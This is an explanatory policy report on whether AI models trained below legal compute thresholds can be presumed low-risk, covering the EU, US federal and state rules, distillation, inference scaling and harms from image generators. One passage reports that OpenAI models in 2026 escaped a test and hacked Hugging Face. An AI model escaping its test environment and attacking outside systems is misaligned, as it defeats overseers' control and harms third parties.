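# Can small AI models be presumed low-risk below compute thresholds?

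## What do compute thresholds measure, and how do laws treat models below them?

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff that determines which artificial intelligence (AI) models face safety duties, based on the number of operations computers performed to train them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws with such thresholds, and the US federal government had a rule with one from October 2023 to January 2025. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted only 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the European threshold, from 12 developers, and far fewer pass the American one. Nearly all other models, from chatbots that run on a phone to programs that design proteins, fall below the thresholds. Whether those models can be presumed low-risk depends first on what the thresholds measure and how the laws treat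 models below them.

### Counting training compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training consists of running examples through the network, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. This work consists of multiplication and addition, and each arithmetic step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. It is an amount, whereas a chip's performance is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

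For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula only for "dense" models, those that use every parameter on every token. The Commission accepts any estimation method that comes within 30% of the true figure.

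The smallest and largest models in the Llama 3.1 family, which Meta released in 2024, have 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training a model of the smaller size on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Training one of the larger size on about the same amount of text takes about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the American threshold of 10^26. The smaller model's estimate is about 1/14 of the European threshold and 1/140 of the American one.

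The formula also shows how far small models are from the thresholds. The 8-billion-parameter model would need about 200 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the largest training set among the Commission's worked examples. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 FLOP. A model that fits on a phone is practically certain to fall below both thresholds.

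However, a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The two methods give roughly the same total. There is less agreement on what the total should include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The EU also counts much of the work that comes after. Neither total includes inference compute, the computation a finished model uses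 to answer its users.

### Three kinds of model under one line

A sub-threshold model is any model trained with less compute than the threshold in the law under discussion. These models have little else in common.

Some models below compute thresholds are frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but were trained with unusually little compute. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given level of ability, a trend known as algorithmic efficiency. Developers can also use distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains much of the larger model's ability. If a low threshold misses a dangerous model of this kind, the reason is that compute no longer tracks ability.

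Small general-purpose models raise a different worry, which is what a person could do with one in private, even though it is less capable than the leading models. These models can write, translate and program. Many are on-device models, small enough to run on a phone or laptop without a remote server. Many are also open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters.

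Another group is specialised models, which do one kind of task. Examples are image generators, voice cloners, and biological design tools, which developers train on data such as protein or DNA sequences to predict or design biological molecules. General ability is irrelevant here, because a model that cannot hold a conversation may still be very good at the one task that matters. Evidence that one of these groups is low-risk does little to show that the others are, and several of the laws below exclude these groups for different reasons.

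### The 2023 US executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could also pose serious security risks. The companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the training process and the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

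The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, which is a thousand times lower and less than the 8-billion-parameter language model in the example above would need. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Developers did not have to report models below them, but anyone with a sufficiently large computing cluster had to report the cluster, regardless of what they trained on it.

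President Trump revoked the order, including its separate biological threshold, when he took office in January 2025. None of the laws described below replaces that threshold.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most layered of these laws, and the only one that places substantial duties on providers of general-purpose models below the main compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model (roughly, whoever puts it on the EU market) must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two duties. The technical documentation must include evaluation results, but only providers of models in a higher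 tier must evaluate and reduce large-scale risks.

That tier is for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers must also test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A model falls in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

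Providers can rebut the presumption. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Arguing that safeguards make the model safe will not succeed, because the Commission considers that a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

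A model below 10^25 can enter the higher tier in two ways. It qualifies if it in fact has high-impact capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission may also designate it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the size of the model and its data, its inputs and outputs, the number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can reach. So the Act can cover an efficiently trained frontier model, at least on paper. In practice, such a model could be missed. In the Commission's reading, until it adopts further benchmarks, providers have to notify it only about models that reach the compute threshold or heavily modify a model already in the higher tier. Someone other than the provider has to identify any other model that qualifies.

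The guidelines count the compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and for generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. They exclude evaluations, failed experiments and, most importantly for small models, the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. If one company trains a small model on the answers of another company's large model, the compute used to train the large model doesn't count toward the small model's total. The position is less clear when a company distils its own model, because the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model and mentions distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries between models hard to draw.

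Those who modify another developer's model rarely become its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the cut-off at a modification that uses one-third of the original model's training compute, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. Above it, a model that generates language, or images or video from text, ordinarily counts as general-purpose. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP counts, while a speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP does not, because it does only one thing. Weather models don't count at any size, and by the same reasoning most biological design tools wouldn't either. Image generators may fall on either side of the threshold, since the one among the Commission's examples was trained with about 10^23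 FLOP.

Legislators amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the 10^25 presumption. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual material of people without their consent. The ban depends on what a system produces, regardless of compute, which makes it one of the few new rules aimed directly at what small image models can do.

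### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature tried a stricter approach in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. It covered only models whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a new covered model, while one altered with less would have remained a derivative of the original.

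Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and his veto message is the best-known official case against compute thresholds. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, or more so, and that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He asked whether to use a threshold based on cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

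The next month, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, replied that compute only selects which models to test, and that any restrictions should depend on the results. Testing every new model would be expensive for start-ups and require thousands of evaluations of models that "foreseeably do not pose a risk". This is a fair answer to the suggestion that regulators could measure risk directly, because somebody still has to choose what to measure. It is a weaker answer to the point about specialised models, since the article concedes that compute thresholds suit some harms poorly, including non-consensual sexual imagery, and leaves those to other rules. Newsom's position also had a gap, because his veto put no duty on small specialised models and left large ones without any under state law.

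### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law with the same compute threshold. The law, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A biological design tool trained only on protein sequences would therefore fall outside the law even if its training used 10^27 operations.

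*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as amended that September, describes two levels of duties. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

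Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it, in part by removing foundation models below the compute threshold. The law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving those models but does not require it. The framework also applies only to a company's frontier models, so even the largest developer has no obligations under SB 53 for a small model it releases alongside its flagship.

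New York's RAISE Act originally had a wider scope. According to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a review by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, the original text had a similar compute threshold and a floor of $100 million in compute cost, and it also covered distilled models. The think tank, citing the law firm Cooley, says the March 2026 amendments removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and adopted California's wording. Of the provisions in these American laws, the distillation clause came closest to covering models based on where their abilities came from. California's wording counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a fine-tuned copy of a large model stays above the threshold. But the count seems to start from zero for a smaller model trained from scratch on the large model's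 answers.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 uses the same 10^26 definition and takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Neither state adds duties for models below the compute threshold.

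Models below the thresholds are still subject to other laws. Rules on discrimination and automated decisions in Colorado, Illinois and California govern how people use a system, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, and they apply regardless of what the system cost to train. But they do not require developers to check a small model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

### Leaving a model out and calling it safe

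Lawmakers can leave a model outside a rule to direct regulators' attention elsewhere, without claiming that the model is safe. This distinction is central to the dispute over small models, and critics and defenders of thresholds often argue past each other by ignoring it. Newsom's warning about a "false sense of security" is an objection to treating small models as safe, while defenders usually see thresholds as a way to decide where regulators will look.

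As worded, nearly all the laws treat compute above a threshold as a sign of possible risk without presuming that models below it are safe. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, compute above 10^25 is evidence of high-impact capabilities, but nothing in the article makes compute below 10^25 evidence of their absence. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as one of several relevant approximations of ability, and the threshold as an initial one complemented by the power to designate models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says more directly that some models below the state-of-the-art threshold may also pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. The 2023 executive order set a second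 threshold a thousand times lower for biology, so its drafters presumably did not think everything under 10^26 was harmless. SB 53 requests voluntary incident reports for models below its threshold, which would be pointless if those models could not cause incidents.

Two European texts come closer to declaring small models low-risk, though neither is specifically about dangerous models. One treats compute below 10^23 FLOP as evidence that a model is not general-purpose, but generality is a different property from risk. The other, the Commission's published answers to common questions, labels all AI systems outside the Act's listed categories "minimal to no risk", but this classification depends on a system's purpose and doesn't consider compute.

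The presumption of low risk appears mostly in the argument for thresholds. Transformer's phrase about models that foreseeably pose no risk is an empirical prediction that a search below the threshold would find too little risk to justify the effort. The American state laws depend on that prediction more than EU law does, because they give no official the power to extend the rules to an individual dangerous model below the threshold. They also make the prediction hard to check, since a developer with no duty to test a model or report what it does will often have no results to show.

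## Does training compute still show which general-purpose models are dangerous?

General-purpose models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The prediction that models below a compute threshold pose little danger relies on this correlation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the most careful case for relying on it, and *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the best-known case against. Both papers were written when the leading language models were also the ones trained with the most compute, which was no longer reliably true by the end of 2026.

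### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, link compute to risk in steps. They start from scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls predictably as developers increase its parameters, data and compute. Lower loss usually brings better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can be used for more dangerous purposes, and more people come to rely on it, so its failures matter more.

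Each of these steps is approximate. Some abilities appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, and performance on a few tasks got worse with scale. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well institutions cope with misuse. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

They favour it anyway, mostly for practical reasons. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can estimate the compute before there is a model to test. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold normally gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can train a model to fail a particular test without removing the ability being tested. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares most small firms. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a 10^25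 FLOP run at about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million.

Like Transformer, they want to use compute only to select models for testing, and to base safeguards on the results. They think a developer who took precautions on crossing the threshold should be able to drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. They also think most AI rules should ignore compute, since any general-purpose model can cause copyright and privacy problems, and discrimination depends on how people use a model. They are unsure that compute thresholds make sense at all for biological design tools, because there is little evidence of scaling laws for them, data quality matters more, and training takes roughly a hundred times less compute.

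For general-purpose models, though, they do predict that low compute generally means low risk. They write that the filter removes a large group of models "highly unlikely to pose risks of large-scale societal harm", but they allow that some low-compute models could be exceptions.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too fast, to support a fixed threshold. She points out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than a higher or lower number.

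Hooker's main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models by test scores. Over two years, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. She credits cleaner training data and better training methods, including fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses.

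These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability. They are weaker evidence about compute, which also depends on the amount of training text. They also don't show that small models have overtaken the leading closed models, because the leaderboard didn't rank those.

Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Researchers can forecast loss from compute fairly well, but they have a poor record of forecasting which abilities will appear at which scale. Nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place without knowing how much compute it takes to produce a model that can help with a cyberattack. She adds that some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised personal data, grow with scale, but that researchers already see them in models far below both thresholds.

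She recommends that governments state which risks worry them and specify exactly how to count FLOP. She proposes replacing a fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of performance.

Heim and Koessler criticised Hooker's essay for lacking nuance about what thresholds are for, yet they cite it when they call compute a crude proxy. Both sides want other measures alongside compute and expect any fixed number to go out of date. Heim and Koessler discuss a threshold that would stay a factor of ten below the largest training run to date. The two sides disagree about whether compute is good enough for the initial sorting of models. Hooker's index would probably track danger better, but most of it couldn't be measured until a model exists. Her percentile threshold would keep the number of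 regulated models manageable, but it would always exclude most models, however dangerous the typical model became.

### Better training methods

The most familiar reason for thresholds to go out of date is algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. At exactly threefold, the time for a tenfold fall is:

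t = ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

So an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^25 about two years later. After roughly four and a half years it would take 7 × 10^23, the training compute of the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The estimate is loose because Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold fall could take anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years.

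The extrapolation to small models is doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured gain depends on scale. The largest contribution came from switching to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and its advantage over the older design grows with the size of the training run. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than is usually estimated. Their study covers methods introduced up to 2023, so it leaves out recent advances in reinforcement learning.

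Newer data suggest that progress in leading models has sped up. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This rate doesn't measure efficiency alone, because larger training runs also lower loss. The models' measured capabilities did not accelerate as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

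Defenders of thresholds reply that more efficient training helps every developer, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). If methods become ten times more efficient, a developer with 10^25 FLOP can match an older 10^26 model, and a developer with 10^26 can build what would once have taken 10^27. The largest developers should therefore encounter each new hazard first, and they can warn everyone else if they test for it and report what they find.

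The reply is a good reason to watch the largest developers but a weaker reason to ignore small models, because it concerns where a hazard first appears. A small model that later gains the same ability will be just as useful to an attacker, unless defences have improved by then. Transformer's defence of thresholds acknowledges that smaller models will probably gain dangerous abilities and that thresholds might then have to fall, but it sets this problem aside.

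Heim and Koessler treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a compute threshold needs to fall, since society may adapt to a given ability and make it less dangerous. They also warn that as training gets cheaper, a threshold lowered to keep tracking the same level of ability will cover more and more start-ups and academic groups, all of which regulators will have to oversee.

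### Distillation

Distillation can move ability into a small model much faster than general progress does. Suppose a developer uses a 405-billion-parameter "teacher" model to generate 1 trillion tokens of text, then trains an 8-billion-parameter "student" model on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
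|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text | 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12 | 8.1 × 10^23 |
| Student trains on it | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Total for the student | | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Teacher's own training | | about 4 × 10^25 |

The student's total compute, including the compute used to generate its training text, is less than a tenth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would stay under the threshold even if the developer discarded nine of every ten tokens the teacher generated. It would exceed the threshold only if it also included the compute used to train the teacher, which the European guidelines exclude when the teacher belongs to another company.

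A student model trained with little compute isn't necessarily as capable as its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that distillation and related methods can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to a factor of ten. That figure rests partly on assuming that a model a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the compute. In the one set of experiments they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, so tenfold is better read as an upper limit than as a typical result.

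The argument that large developers encounter hazards first applies here too. A student learns from an existing teacher, and if the teacher is above the threshold, its developer should have tested it. But those tests don't bind whoever trains the student, who may be a different company in a different country and may release the parameters to anyone. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer who trains a large teacher, never releases it, and sells only the student. They propose applying the duties to any student whose teacher was above the threshold, much as New York's original distillation clause would have done. Their alternative is a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU, but the student in the example would still fall below it.

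### Reinforcement learning, inference and tools

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. This was reasonable in 2024 because later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of for a language model was 14%. Since then, reinforcement learning has become a main source of new abilities.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. He published figures that show the effect. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to a larger gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o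 and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. He credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The models were not all tested under the same conditions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

European and Californian law both count reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, so developers can't stay under the thresholds by shifting compute to it from pre-training. But the shift weakens the scaling-law argument, because researchers established scaling laws for pre-training. Two models with the same total may differ widely in ability if their developers divided the compute differently between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

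Training compute totals exclude inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model after training. A user can get better answers from a model by having it reason longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. On suitable tasks, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. The gains level off at about that point for most tasks, but they continue further in mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check the attempts.

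Pistillo and Villalobos list four gaps in training-compute thresholds: inference, distillation and other reuse of existing models, heavy fine-tuning where a law doesn't count it, and model expansion. The 2023 executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a finished model and training the enlarged version, which takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch.

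Tools also add ability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model that is unremarkable on its own can become a powerful agent once software gives it a memory, access to other programs and the chance to act repeatedly. Someone can build that software long after the developer has trained the model and added up the FLOP. Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for picking out models that merit attention, a position close to Heim and Koessler's.

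Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggest that regulators set the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer. A tenfold buffer is smaller than the top of that range, and much smaller than the hundredfold saving that Pistillo and Villalobos attribute to inference. Heim and Koessler also expect the leading models to stay ahead, because they can use the same improvements, some of which work better on larger models. They are probably right about the ranking, but a lower-ranked model could still be capable enough to help someone break into a hospital's network.

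Cost and speed limit how much a small model can gain from extra inference compute. An answer that uses a thousand times more compute costs about a thousand times more. Few commercial services could afford that, though an attacker who needs only one good answer might. On a phone, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours. Heavy use of inference therefore favours people who can rent a data centre, even when the model would fit on a laptop.

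### Leading models below 10^26

The clearest evidence that a fixed threshold can miss leading models comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training.

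An earlier sign came in 2025, when Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Many observers expected the other leading developers to pass that level too.

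Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, would not count as frontier models under the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations.

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish also blames the law's 10^26 compute threshold for this gap, although he says that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures.

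The disclosure is also a problem for one of compute's practical advantages, that people outside a company can verify it. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. One of them, Vladimir Nesov, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models and now thought that too high. Heim and Koessler claimed that cloud companies could verify a developer's compute, and that may still be true. But the public can't verify it while laboratories keep the figures secret, and the law gives a developer below the threshold little reason to publish them.

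McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and his word "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 FLOP. He also guesses that methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third. If so, matching the first version of Fable 5 would still take around 10^26 FLOP, which few developers can afford.

The statement is also not evidence that small or on-device models are dangerous. A training run just under 10^26 FLOP is still about 140 times larger than the one in the 8-billion-parameter example. Anthropic's models fall below the threshold because an efficient developer with a great deal of hardware built them, and they run in data centres the company controls. A model on a laptop lacks their ability and their safeguards, and its risk depends on what people can do with it there.

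## What harm have small and specialised models done or made possible?

A small model adds to danger only if it lets someone do harm that would otherwise have been harder or impossible. Researchers call this addition marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
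2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The dangers they described may be real, but the studies had not shown that open-weight models increased those dangers.

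The steps work equally well for models below the threshold, but much depends on the baseline. A small model may add a great deal compared with having no AI, but very little compared with the larger models people can already use, except that people can use it without the developer monitoring them. The evidence also varies by type of model. Image generators have already harmed many people, while the worrying findings about biological design tools come from laboratories and computer tests, and much of the case against small language models is a projection.

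### Image generators

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in 2022, took very little compute to train. Replicate, a site that hosts AI models, reproduces the developers' figure of 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for the first version. An A100 can perform about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second at most. Assuming the developers achieved 30% of that speed, the training compute was:

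150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 1/200 of the European threshold and 1/2,000 of the American one. Older and simpler models have also done harm. DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, used a lightweight model, according to *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026). People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies still circulate.

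The best figures on AI-made child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Its analysts found 3,443 AI-made videos that year, compared with 13 in 2024. They placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

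The total rose by only 14%, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). If that total includes the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, so all the growth was in video.

These are counts of files that analysts examined, and they are a poor guide to how much material exists. Analysts label a file as AI-made if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes. Often they can recognise a fake only because they know the victim and know the event never happened, so they probably count some convincing fakes as photographs. The counts also don't show how many victims there are, because one creator may make a large set showing the same child, as IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out.

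AI-generated imagery still appears in a small share of confirmed reports of child sexual abuse imagery. The IWF recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193 (*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). It confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds that year (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026), so about one in 640 involved such AI imagery.

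Children's own reports are also increasing. In the first half of 2026, a UK service that helps under-18s remove sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of images the children believed to be fake, more than the 397 it received in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

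Investigators rarely disclose which model an offender used, so the share of this material that came from models below the thresholds is unknown. But the IWF describes offenders customising image models on ordinary home computers and trading the results. On one dark web forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 customised models, including some that offenders had trained on images of known victims.

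Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of sexual fakes from open-weight image models to be considerable, even though such fakes are older than these models. People made them with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 using simpler machine learning. Users can adapt an open-weight model to depict a specific person, and once someone shares the adapted version, people with no technical skill can use it. Users can also easily get around an open model's safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model can block requests for such fakes.

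Defenders of compute thresholds reply that these harms call for rules on use and distribution. Kapoor and colleagues' analysis partly supports this view. Stopping the spread of general-purpose image models isn't feasible, because many image models run on a phone or laptop, but cracking down on versions tailored to abuse is feasible. Defenders also say that large developers' products can cause the same harm. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, criticises technology companies for launching generators without adequate safeguards.

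Several laws already apply regardless of compute:

- **European Union:** The Digital Omnibus ban on abusive image generators is in force. As of March 2026, legislators were also negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create or possess a model designed to produce child sexual abuse material.
- **United Kingdom:** AI-made child sexual abuse material is illegal however realistic it is and however someone made it. In March 2026 the IWF expected Parliament to pass, within weeks, a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a generator for it.
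- **United States:** Prosecutors can use child abuse or obscenity laws against people who produce the material, but as of March 2026 no federal law explicitly banned the generators. One district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones.

Lowering the thresholds in the American frontier laws would do little about these harms. SB 53's risk framework concerns single catastrophic incidents, whereas image abuse harms its victims one at a time. Defenders of the thresholds are probably right that frontier laws are poorly suited to preventing image abuse, but image generators are not low-risk.

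### Biological design tools

Biological design tools can become very good at their task with little compute because they learn only one kind of thing. A protein model learns from sequences built from 20 kinds of amino acid, whereas a chatbot has to learn grammar, history, programming and much else. The protein sequences come from organisms that survived, so they contain a lot of information about which combinations work.

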